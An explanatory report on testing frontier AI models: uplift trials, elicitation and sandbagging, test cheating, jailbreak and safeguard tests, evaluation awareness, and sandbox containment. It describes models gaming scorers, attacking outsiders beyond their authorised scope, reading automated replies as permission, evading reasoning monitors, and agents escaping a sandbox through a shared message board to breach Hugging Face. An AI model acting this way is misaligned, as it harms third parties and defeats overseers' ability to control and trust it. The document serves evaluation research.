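A model can answer many virology questions correctly and still be of little help to someone learning the subject. To measure how much a model helps, researchers give one group access to models and another only the internet, then compare how well they do on the same tasks. They call the difference uplift and often express it as a ratio. If 20 percent succeed with a model and 10 percent without one, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference.

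Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison on computers. Their 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved, and were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With models, they beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts accuracy at about 5 percent without models and 17 percent with them. The ratio of those two figures is about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model. On those figures, novices with models improved a lot but still got most answers wrong, which matters if one wrong answer is enough to ruin an experiment.

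In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site studied the question in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to a group with models or a group with only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which the team registered before the trial began, was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

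Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). The models' safety filters were off, so they can't explain the result.

The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. Because completion rates were low, the team pooled the evidence from all five tasks in the trial, the core three and two simpler ones. This analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance. For a typical task the estimated ratio was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval runs from models making people about a quarter less likely to succeed to making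 them more than two and a half times as likely, and no effect is well within it.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems about right. There were also signs of a small effect. At 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people had got that far in the group with models than in the other group.

The trial is already a poor guide to current models, though. Its participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. One of the researchers, Joe Torres, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the think tank RAND, made it clearer how much this mattered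 by re-examining the participants' conversations and notebooks.

In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a collection before assembling anything. By the original count, 56 people in the group with models had requested the right ones but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor lab skills were the obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method. That puts the success rate at 41 percent (12 of 29), about twice the 21 percent (12 of 56) that the original count implied. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. But choosing fragments is a computing problem, which a model ought to be useful for, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes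 that misled people in 2025.

A new trial could therefore find a larger effect. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so we can only guess how much a beginner in the laboratory would gain from better advice.

The reason is probably time more than money. METR (2026), in a post on the lessons of the trial, which it helped to run, puts the cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. But the trial took four people over a year, during which developers released four new frontier models. A company that releases a model a few weeks after finishing it cannot wait that long. METR suggests running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. In between, developers would release models based on the quick tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial turned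 out badly. This works only if a release is reversible, and a developer cannot add safeguards to copies of a model that the public has already downloaded.

Even a large and certain uplift would not give the probability of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and somebody still has to judge how many people would try. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected such judgements from specialists and from forecasters with good records. The trial also provides little direct evidence about skilled teams, the focus of thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

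### Elicitation

In all three instruments, a high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. If a model finishes "The Last Ones", it is able to, however clumsily the testers set it up, but if it fails, the testers may simply have used it badly. A low score is therefore reassuring only to the extent that testers tried to draw out the best performance the model is capable of, which is called *elicitation*.

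Some of the work of measuring what a model can do goes into giving it tools. A model, like a programmer, makes more mistakes when it can't run its own code. Developers usually know best which harness suits their model. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

Test scores also depend on how much computing power a model is allowed to use. AISI let each attempt at its simulations use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more. A score that is still rising at the limit reflects the limit as well as the model's ability.

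The number of tries can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing an attack on each independent try. Testers who run it ten times will most likely see ten failures (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82) and report a score of zero. A criminal who runs it 200 times has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98), if nobody notices the failures. A test for rare but serious abilities therefore needs many attempts, or partial credit for intermediate steps.

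A model that refuses to do a task may appear unable to do it. On one of their tasks, a virology design problem, Zhang and colleagues scored every refusal as zero. That is a reasonable measure of what an ordinary user would get, but a poor measure of what someone would get after defeating the refusals. Testers therefore ask for a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that protections on the public version can hide what a model can do, and that rate limits may prevent outsiders from running it often enough. They recognise that a version without refusals is itself a risk, since a dishonest tester could use it for an attack. METR (2026) received the finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI called a "railfree" version, presumably with such protections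 removed.

Outside testers rarely have enough time for all of this. SecureBio agreed to test Astra in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and it cut back what it tested. A standard that several testing organisations have adopted says at least 20 business days are often necessary. A rushed test can still show that a model has a dangerous ability, but the lack of time may be the reason it finds none.

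In trials with people, the results depend on how well the participants use the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed novices who were using models, so the novices were getting less out of the models than simply giving them the questions did. In Active Site's laboratory, 40 percent of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, despite four hours of training in how to use a model. Such a trial measures the model and its users together, which is appropriate for predicting what beginners will do soon. But users improve with practice, and people build better tools around a model after its release, so Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

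The hardest problem for elicitation is deliberate underperformance by the model, often called *sandbagging*. A model might infer that a high score in hacking would lead to restrictions, and give wrong answers to avoid them. More computing power or better tools won't help much if the model is deliberately underperforming. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. A model would need that ability to sandbag, but having it is no evidence that the model does so.

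Testers look for sandbagging in several ways. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers access to the model's written reasoning, which can help to distinguish a refusal or a poor effort from a real limit. An odd pattern of scores is another warning sign, such as when a model solves hard problems in harmless chemistry but fails easy ones about poisons. With deeper access, testers can train the model briefly on the task itself. If its score rises sharply after a few examples, it probably had the ability all along. None of these methods is conclusive, since a model might keep its intention out of its written reasoning. But sandbagging can only lower a score, so it is a strong reason to doubt a finding that some later model cannot take over a simulated network, but no reason to doubt the finding that Mythos Preview can.

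### When the model cheats

A model can also raise its score without doing the work. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it used its interim submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it got hold of hidden code that contained the expected answer.

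METR then had to decide how to count these attempts, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on the decision.

| How METR counted cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range METR considers reliable |

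Each of these rules can distort the estimate. A model that cheats at a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure probably gives too low a figure. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the interval in the middle row extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

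The most informative rule depends on the danger being tested for. If the worry is hacking, getting around the test's restrictions may be the ability that testers want to measure. If the worry is that a model could automate AI research, finding a stored answer is weak evidence of that ability, because a real research problem doesn't come with one.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in what models can do. The conclusion may well be right, and METR was open about its basis. But an outside test is most valuable when it doesn't depend on the developer's figures, and here METR's own measurement had failed. The trend is also weak support, because an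 outside test should be able to catch a model that departs from it.

Testers can reduce cheating by fixing the test environment and stating the rules more clearly. METR suspects that its prompts and task wording affected how often the model cheated. Testers also have to read records of what the model did, because they can't tell from the final score whether it solved the task or cheated.

### When a test becomes too easy

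A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer separates one from another. This makes it hard to rank models, but it is a bigger problem for safety. A test of dangerous abilities is most useful when it provides good evidence that a model lacks them, and a saturated test can't do that.

A test becomes less informative when models that could not provide dangerous help usually pass it too, as this example with invented numbers shows. Before the test, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model could really help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The test is a set of difficult questions. A model that could help would fail it only 5 percent of the time, and a model that could not would fail it 90 percent of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1.4 percent. Now suppose that models have become so good at answering questions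 that even one of no practical help passes 90 percent of the time, while a dangerous one passes 99 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance rises only from 20 percent to about 22 percent, so the developer has learned almost nothing from the test.

This is roughly what happened in biology. According to METR, companies could until recently help rule out the danger by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on questions about their own specialities. Later that year, Active Site's trial showed that a model with expert-level scores does not necessarily make beginners capable in the laboratory. Developers could therefore no longer use the scores to rule out the danger, but the questions were too far removed from laboratory work for high scores to demonstrate it.

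Hacking tests are also quickly becoming too easy for the best models. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cybersecurity abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though it is unclear whether they started a new one. AISI expects that simulations without defenders will soon be so easy that they no longer distinguish the best models, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and staff who respond to an intrusion. OpenAI had already run into this problem with Astra and ExploitBench.

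Models can still fail harder tests for a while, but these take months to build, and models may improve enough to pass them in less time than that. If a developer has no test that its model can fail, it has to use slower trials or err on the side of caution, as OpenAI did with Astra. METR advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. It estimates that recent filters against biological and chemical misuse took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for proof of danger would have a dangerous model for months before it had a filter.

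## Testing safeguards and the model's own conduct

When a developer can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, its two remaining arguments are that safeguards stop people from using the ability for harm and that the model won't do harm unprompted. These arguments need separate tests. In a safeguard test, testers try hard to make the system misbehave. To test conduct, they give the model a task and an opportunity to overstep, without pushing it to do so. A model that refuses every request for malware may still break into a server its user never mentioned, because that is the quickest way to finish the task.

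### How a safeguard test works

Testers have to decide whether to attack the model alone, which measures only its trained refusals, or the whole product, with its filters and account limits, which measures what a criminal would face. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work. An attacker would also face those safeguards, so the product may be much harder to misuse than the refusal rate suggests.

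Testing safeguards also requires deciding who attacks, and for how long. By December 2025, UK AISI's experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. A pass-or-fail result would have shown no progress. But AISI also recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats a model's safety rules on many kinds of request. Over several generations of models, that time rose from minutes to several hours, which will deter a casual attacker but not a determined one. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and someone who is handed a finished jailbreak needs very little skill to use it.

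Extra time also helped in 2025, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers found two and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them, so they might have reported both as harmless if they had stopped a few days earlier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how they later combined the two flaws with another weakness into an attack that worked about half the time.

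Testers also have to consider what access an attacker has. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so tests of a downloadable model have to include further training. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that leaving dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard for downloadable protein models, but that it might not survive further training.

Testers also need to define a successful attack. The loosest definition counts any answer that isn't a refusal, while a strict one requires an expert to confirm that the answer would help the attacker. The choice matters because some models respond to dangerous requests with answers that look harmful but are deliberately wrong, so an automated scorer may record a success when the attacker has received nothing useful. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais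 and colleagues, 2026) reports that such answers fooled every automated monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tried in 2025.

A system that refused everything would pass all these tests, so testers also need to send legitimate requests and count how many the system blocks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the attackers' requests and 1 percent of legitimate ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that blocks 99 percent of the harmful requests and 3 percent of the legitimate ones would block 4 more harmful requests and about 20,000 more legitimate ones.

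Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. The filters blocked harmless work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though how reassuring that is depends on how thoroughly people looked for one.

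Safeguards can also get weaker from one model to the next. In November 2026, OpenAI noticed that its new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but considered the problem only partly fixed.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

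Developers and researchers often report the result of a safeguard test as an attack success rate, the percentage of attacks that worked. These rates may not be comparable across studies. For example, three studies might test the same model with the same safeguards, which fail on 5 percent of attempts. The first makes one attempt per request and reports 5 percent. The second makes ten attempts per request and counts the request as a success if any of them works, which gives about 40 percent if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The third also makes ten attempts, but an expert discards the useless answers, which are half of the successes, so it reports 20 percent.

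The choice of requests can change the rate just as much. A set of mildly improper questions will produce more successful attacks than a set about nerve agents, because developers defend most heavily against the worst harms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined such comparisons in 2025 and concluded that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences" (quoted in Vishwarupe and colleagues).

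Even a careful reader may be unable to tell how a study counted successful attacks. Gray Swan, a startup that tests many companies' models, measured how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the probability of compromise for one Nvidia model "across 15 different attacks" was 94.3 percent. This could mean that the average attack worked 94.3 percent of the time, or that there was a 94.3 percent chance of at least one of the 15 working. On the second reading, each attack would need to succeed only about 17 percent of the time (1 − 0.83¹⁵ ≈ 0.94). The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 2.3 percent. The gap between the two models is informative on either reading, provided Gray Swan tested both in the same way, but neither figure should be compared with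 another laboratory's.

The same caution applies to the 91.5 percent refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra. The figure is good evidence that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol against those attacks, but not that Astra is safer than a rival whose maker reports 88 percent. To support such comparisons, Vishwarupe and colleagues want developers to disclose the requests, the exact model version, and the rules and method for scoring the answers. Where publishing the requests would help attackers, they propose that reviewers examine them in confidence.

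### How testers examine conduct

The simplest conduct test is a staged scenario. Testers write a situation in which a model could do its job faster by breaking a rule, run the model many times, and count the violations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized attack target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to measure how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. Fixed scenarios make models easy to compare, but they cover only the failures testers thought of.

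Asking a model what it would do is quicker than watching what it does, but much less reliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated copy of a hacking exercise, at the point where it was about to attack the maintainer of a piece of public software. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that this person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked separately, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it continue the exercise, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 pieces. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped most of the attacks, but 3 of 25 still went ahead.

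In an automated audit, a second model does much of the tester's work. It plays the user and the surrounding computer systems, reacts to what the tested model does, and can return to an earlier point to try a different approach. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that OpenAI's auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that stood in their way and fabricating records without telling the user. Audits are good at finding such failures but poor at estimating how common they are, since the auditor is looking for them. Testers can also count the same result differently. If a model misbehaves in one of three branches of a conversation, they can record a whole failure, a third of one, or none if they count only the last branch.

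Developers also look at real use, which can reveal problems that few people would think to stage. OpenAI has described an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it thought the instruction covered the alerts. A developer can also give a new model tasks that people gave to earlier ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, which produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks.

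### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI came to a less favourable view of Astra. Before the model's release in September 2026, it ran an automated audit based on recent incidents in which models had attacked outsiders during tests. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the audit in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They ran 100 scenarios five times each. Astra had to break into a particular machine on a small network. It started with a summary of earlier failed attempts and appeared to have internet access that nobody had mentioned. Other AI models simulated all the computers and people involved, so nothing Astra did could reach anyone.

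The testers watched for a *supply-chain attack*, in which an intruder reaches a target by corrupting software it uses. Nobody had asked for one, and the software belonged to people outside the exercise. Astra nevertheless looked up its maintainers, wrote malicious code, created fake identities and tried to get the code accepted. It reached that last stage in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

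AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that should block this kind of activity before it starts. The 29.2 percent figure therefore describes what Astra attempts without those filters, not what OpenAI's customers would experience. AISI thinks the filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but it did not measure how much, so the test cannot provide a rate for the finished product.

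Turning the filters off was still the right choice for a test of conduct. With the filters on, testers might have thought Astra had decided against an attack when a filter had cut it short. The result also matters wherever the filters are missing or fail. And a filter that looks for hacking won't help if Astra is just as willing to exceed its instructions in other work, such as moving a client's money.

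The rate applies only to situations like these. AISI wrote scenarios likely to elicit misconduct, and most office work doesn't leave an agent stuck with 20 failed attempts and an unexplained internet connection. But runs often ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour. The original wording listed the networks Astra was allowed to attack but did not say that all others were forbidden. AISI added a sentence saying so in the ten scenarios that had most often led to this behaviour, and completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. However, people rarely write instructions that carefully, and in the four remaining cases Astra attacked despite the explicit prohibition.

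Astra also asked for permission in 82 percent of the runs in those ten scenarios, which neither older model ever did. It always got the same automatic reply, to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. A person might have said no, so the set-up may have removed a chance to prevent the attack. But an agent working unattended overnight may not get a better answer either.

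OpenAI maintained that its own tests showed Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But a model's average over tens of thousands of ordinary tasks can improve while its behaviour in a few difficult situations gets worse, and those are the situations where a model with Astra's hacking skill can do the most damage.

### Evaluation awareness

Astra often suspected that its surroundings were fake. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a problem for every conduct test because the model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. A test may exaggerate the danger if the model attacks a target because it believes the target is simulated and nobody would get hurt, or understate the danger if the model behaves well because it believes someone is checking its conduct.

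In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published evidence of the second effect. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The share rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini.

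To find out whether awareness of being tested caused the good behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning. Covert actions increased when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such thoughts. Awareness was therefore a cause, and some of the improvement probably existed only in the tests. That share would be small if the written remarks captured all of o3's awareness, because awareness rose by about 2 points while covert actions fell by almost 13. But nobody knows how much of its awareness the model did not write down.

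Models can also become more aware of being tested without any safety training. When OpenAI trained a model only for capability in an experimental run, the share of tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. This is a problem for testers, because the most capable models are the ones they most need to understand.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out how this affects a safety claim. They define the differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in comparable real use. Suppose a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and its developer claims that the real rate is below 10 percent. If other evidence suggests a differential of −20 points, the real rate is 25 percent (5 + 20) and the claim is false, although the test seemed to support it. Averaging more test results can't reveal the differential. Over an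 equal mix of tests and real use, a model that always misbehaves in use and never in tests can have the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

The differential weakens some claims more than others. "The model can do this" still holds, because the model did it in the test. "The model does this in 29 percent of cases" becomes doubtful, and "the model does this less often than our limit allows" may be false. These distinctions are useful when reading a system card, though the −20 points in the example are invented. To calculate a real differential, a developer has to know how often the model misbehaves in use, which is what the test was supposed to predict.

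After its report on Astra, AISI ran the supply-chain test on eight models. Järviniemi and colleagues also classified the main reason each model gave when it held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
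| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so a more skilled model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 gave a seemingly more reassuring reason, that an attack would be wrong. But the possibility of a conduct test came up in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, and much more often in those of Anthropic's newer models. AISI therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made its models better behaved or better at recognising the test.

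In November, OpenAI reported in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and did about as well on most conduct tests. thezvi argued that similar scores mean the model's conduct has got worse, since a model that recognises more tests should find it easier to look good. The argument has some merit, but a study OpenAI published that month suggests that awareness can also lower a score.

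Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but its belief about the evaluation's purpose mattered. Models that correctly guessed that they should heed warnings succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, compared with only 22.8 percent for those that thought they should resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick.

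This fits the earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI better than it first appears, because a model that recognises a test for secret rule-breaking can easily guess what the testers want, while a warning in the middle of a coding task is more ambiguous. The match between tests and real cases was only approximate, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, testers can't correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use.

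### Ways around evaluation awareness

Making a test more realistic won't stop a model from calling it fake if the model also finds mistakes that aren't there. For its audit of Astra, AISI used a second model to simulate the computers, gave it extra tools for details it tended to get wrong, and told it to go back and fix any mistake Astra noticed. In the later test of eight models, Astra still stated in 89 percent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. It was sometimes right, but it also called a 64-character file fingerprint fake after miscounting it as 63 characters.

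Tests also have to keep getting more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) explains that a setting realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This affects even tests based on real conversations, because whatever follows once the model does something new has to be simulated. If a model stops mentioning the test, it may believe the setting is real, or it may only have stopped writing down its suspicions. Similarly, UK AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked.

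Another limit of realism is that a model can mistake real people for simulated ones. Mythos 5 did this during AISI's tests in July 2026 and attacked an uninvolved person. It often took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. Every faulty argument AISI identified supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. AISI therefore advises testers to take misbehaviour seriously even when the model says the setting is fake. That seems right, since a model that convinces itself of this during a test may do the same in real use.

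A second approach is to examine the model's internal activity, which can reveal a suspicion of being tested that the model never writes down. Using one such technique, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 stated such a suspicion in roughly 9 percent of one conduct test. The tests and models differ, so these figures don't show exactly how often the suspicion goes unstated, but testers who read only the written reasoning probably miss many cases.

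Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Ivanov, a writer on an online forum, quotes an Anthropic system card on one such experiment. Researchers weakened an internal pattern that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation, and the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Weakening random patterns had a much smaller effect, so the change was probably not just a side effect of tampering with the model.

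This gives testers a rough idea of how a model acts when it is less suspicious. But they still can't tell whether any suspicion is left, because a model may represent "this is a test" in several ways and researchers can suppress only those they have found. Few outsiders have the access needed to do this, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed an agreement in November 2026 with Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internal activity.

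Evidence from real use largely avoids the problem, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and use directly. But even in the real coding work that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models said they thought they were in a test in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. Monitoring also records only the misbehaviour that monitors detect, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. OpenAI had said that most of the evidence for this ability in GPT-6 Astra came from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. That qualification is fair, but it does not show that monitors would catch a model that tried to evade them without being told to.

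The main weakness of evidence from real use is that it arrives late. A new model has no history, and the situations where it would do the most harm may not come up for months. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its earlier judgement. Those incidents were persuasive because its models had attacked real people and organisations, but Anthropic learned from them only after the attacks had happened.

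## Keeping tests from harming outsiders

Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards when they measure its hacking ability, because they want to know the most it can do. The test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it. In 2026 that protection failed repeatedly, and models in tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests.

### What containment has to do

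Testers run a model's commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The simplest way to protect outsiders is to give the sandbox no internet connection, but a model often needs to install software to do its task. OpenAI used an internal server that stored software packages and fetched new ones from the internet. Many of the sandboxes had no direct internet access, but a model that found a flaw in the server could send requests to the internet through it. Everything a model can communicate with is therefore part of the barrier, including software that wasn't designed to contain an attacker.

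Testers also have to limit the credentials they give to test runs, meaning the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems. OpenAI gave many test runs the same key to its package server, so agents that were supposed to work alone could leave files there for one another. Testers need to protect their own keys too, especially those for models with reduced safeguards. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys, though that key gave access only to public models.

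Someone with the authority to stop a test run has to watch it as it happens. If a model gets out of the test environment anyway, the testers must quickly tell anyone whose systems it reached, because a stolen password keeps working until its owner changes it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the two months of events that preceded the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package server and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent deliberately left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, and by May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet. An internal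 team noticed some of this at the time, but the people who later led the response did not know how far it had gone.

On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day agents found another way to the internet and rebuilt the message board.

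Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They used credentials that its users had left in a public dataset, and unknown flaws in its systems, to run code on dozens of servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got its own alert on July 19, connected it to the breach the next day, informed Hugging Face, and went public on July 21. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counts the breach among 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

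For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct. According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by the website noze, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

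The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to a separate summary by Greenblatt, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation within four hours. They spent the following days trying to make the scorer accept it, because they had read online that the scorer checked how an agent found its answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

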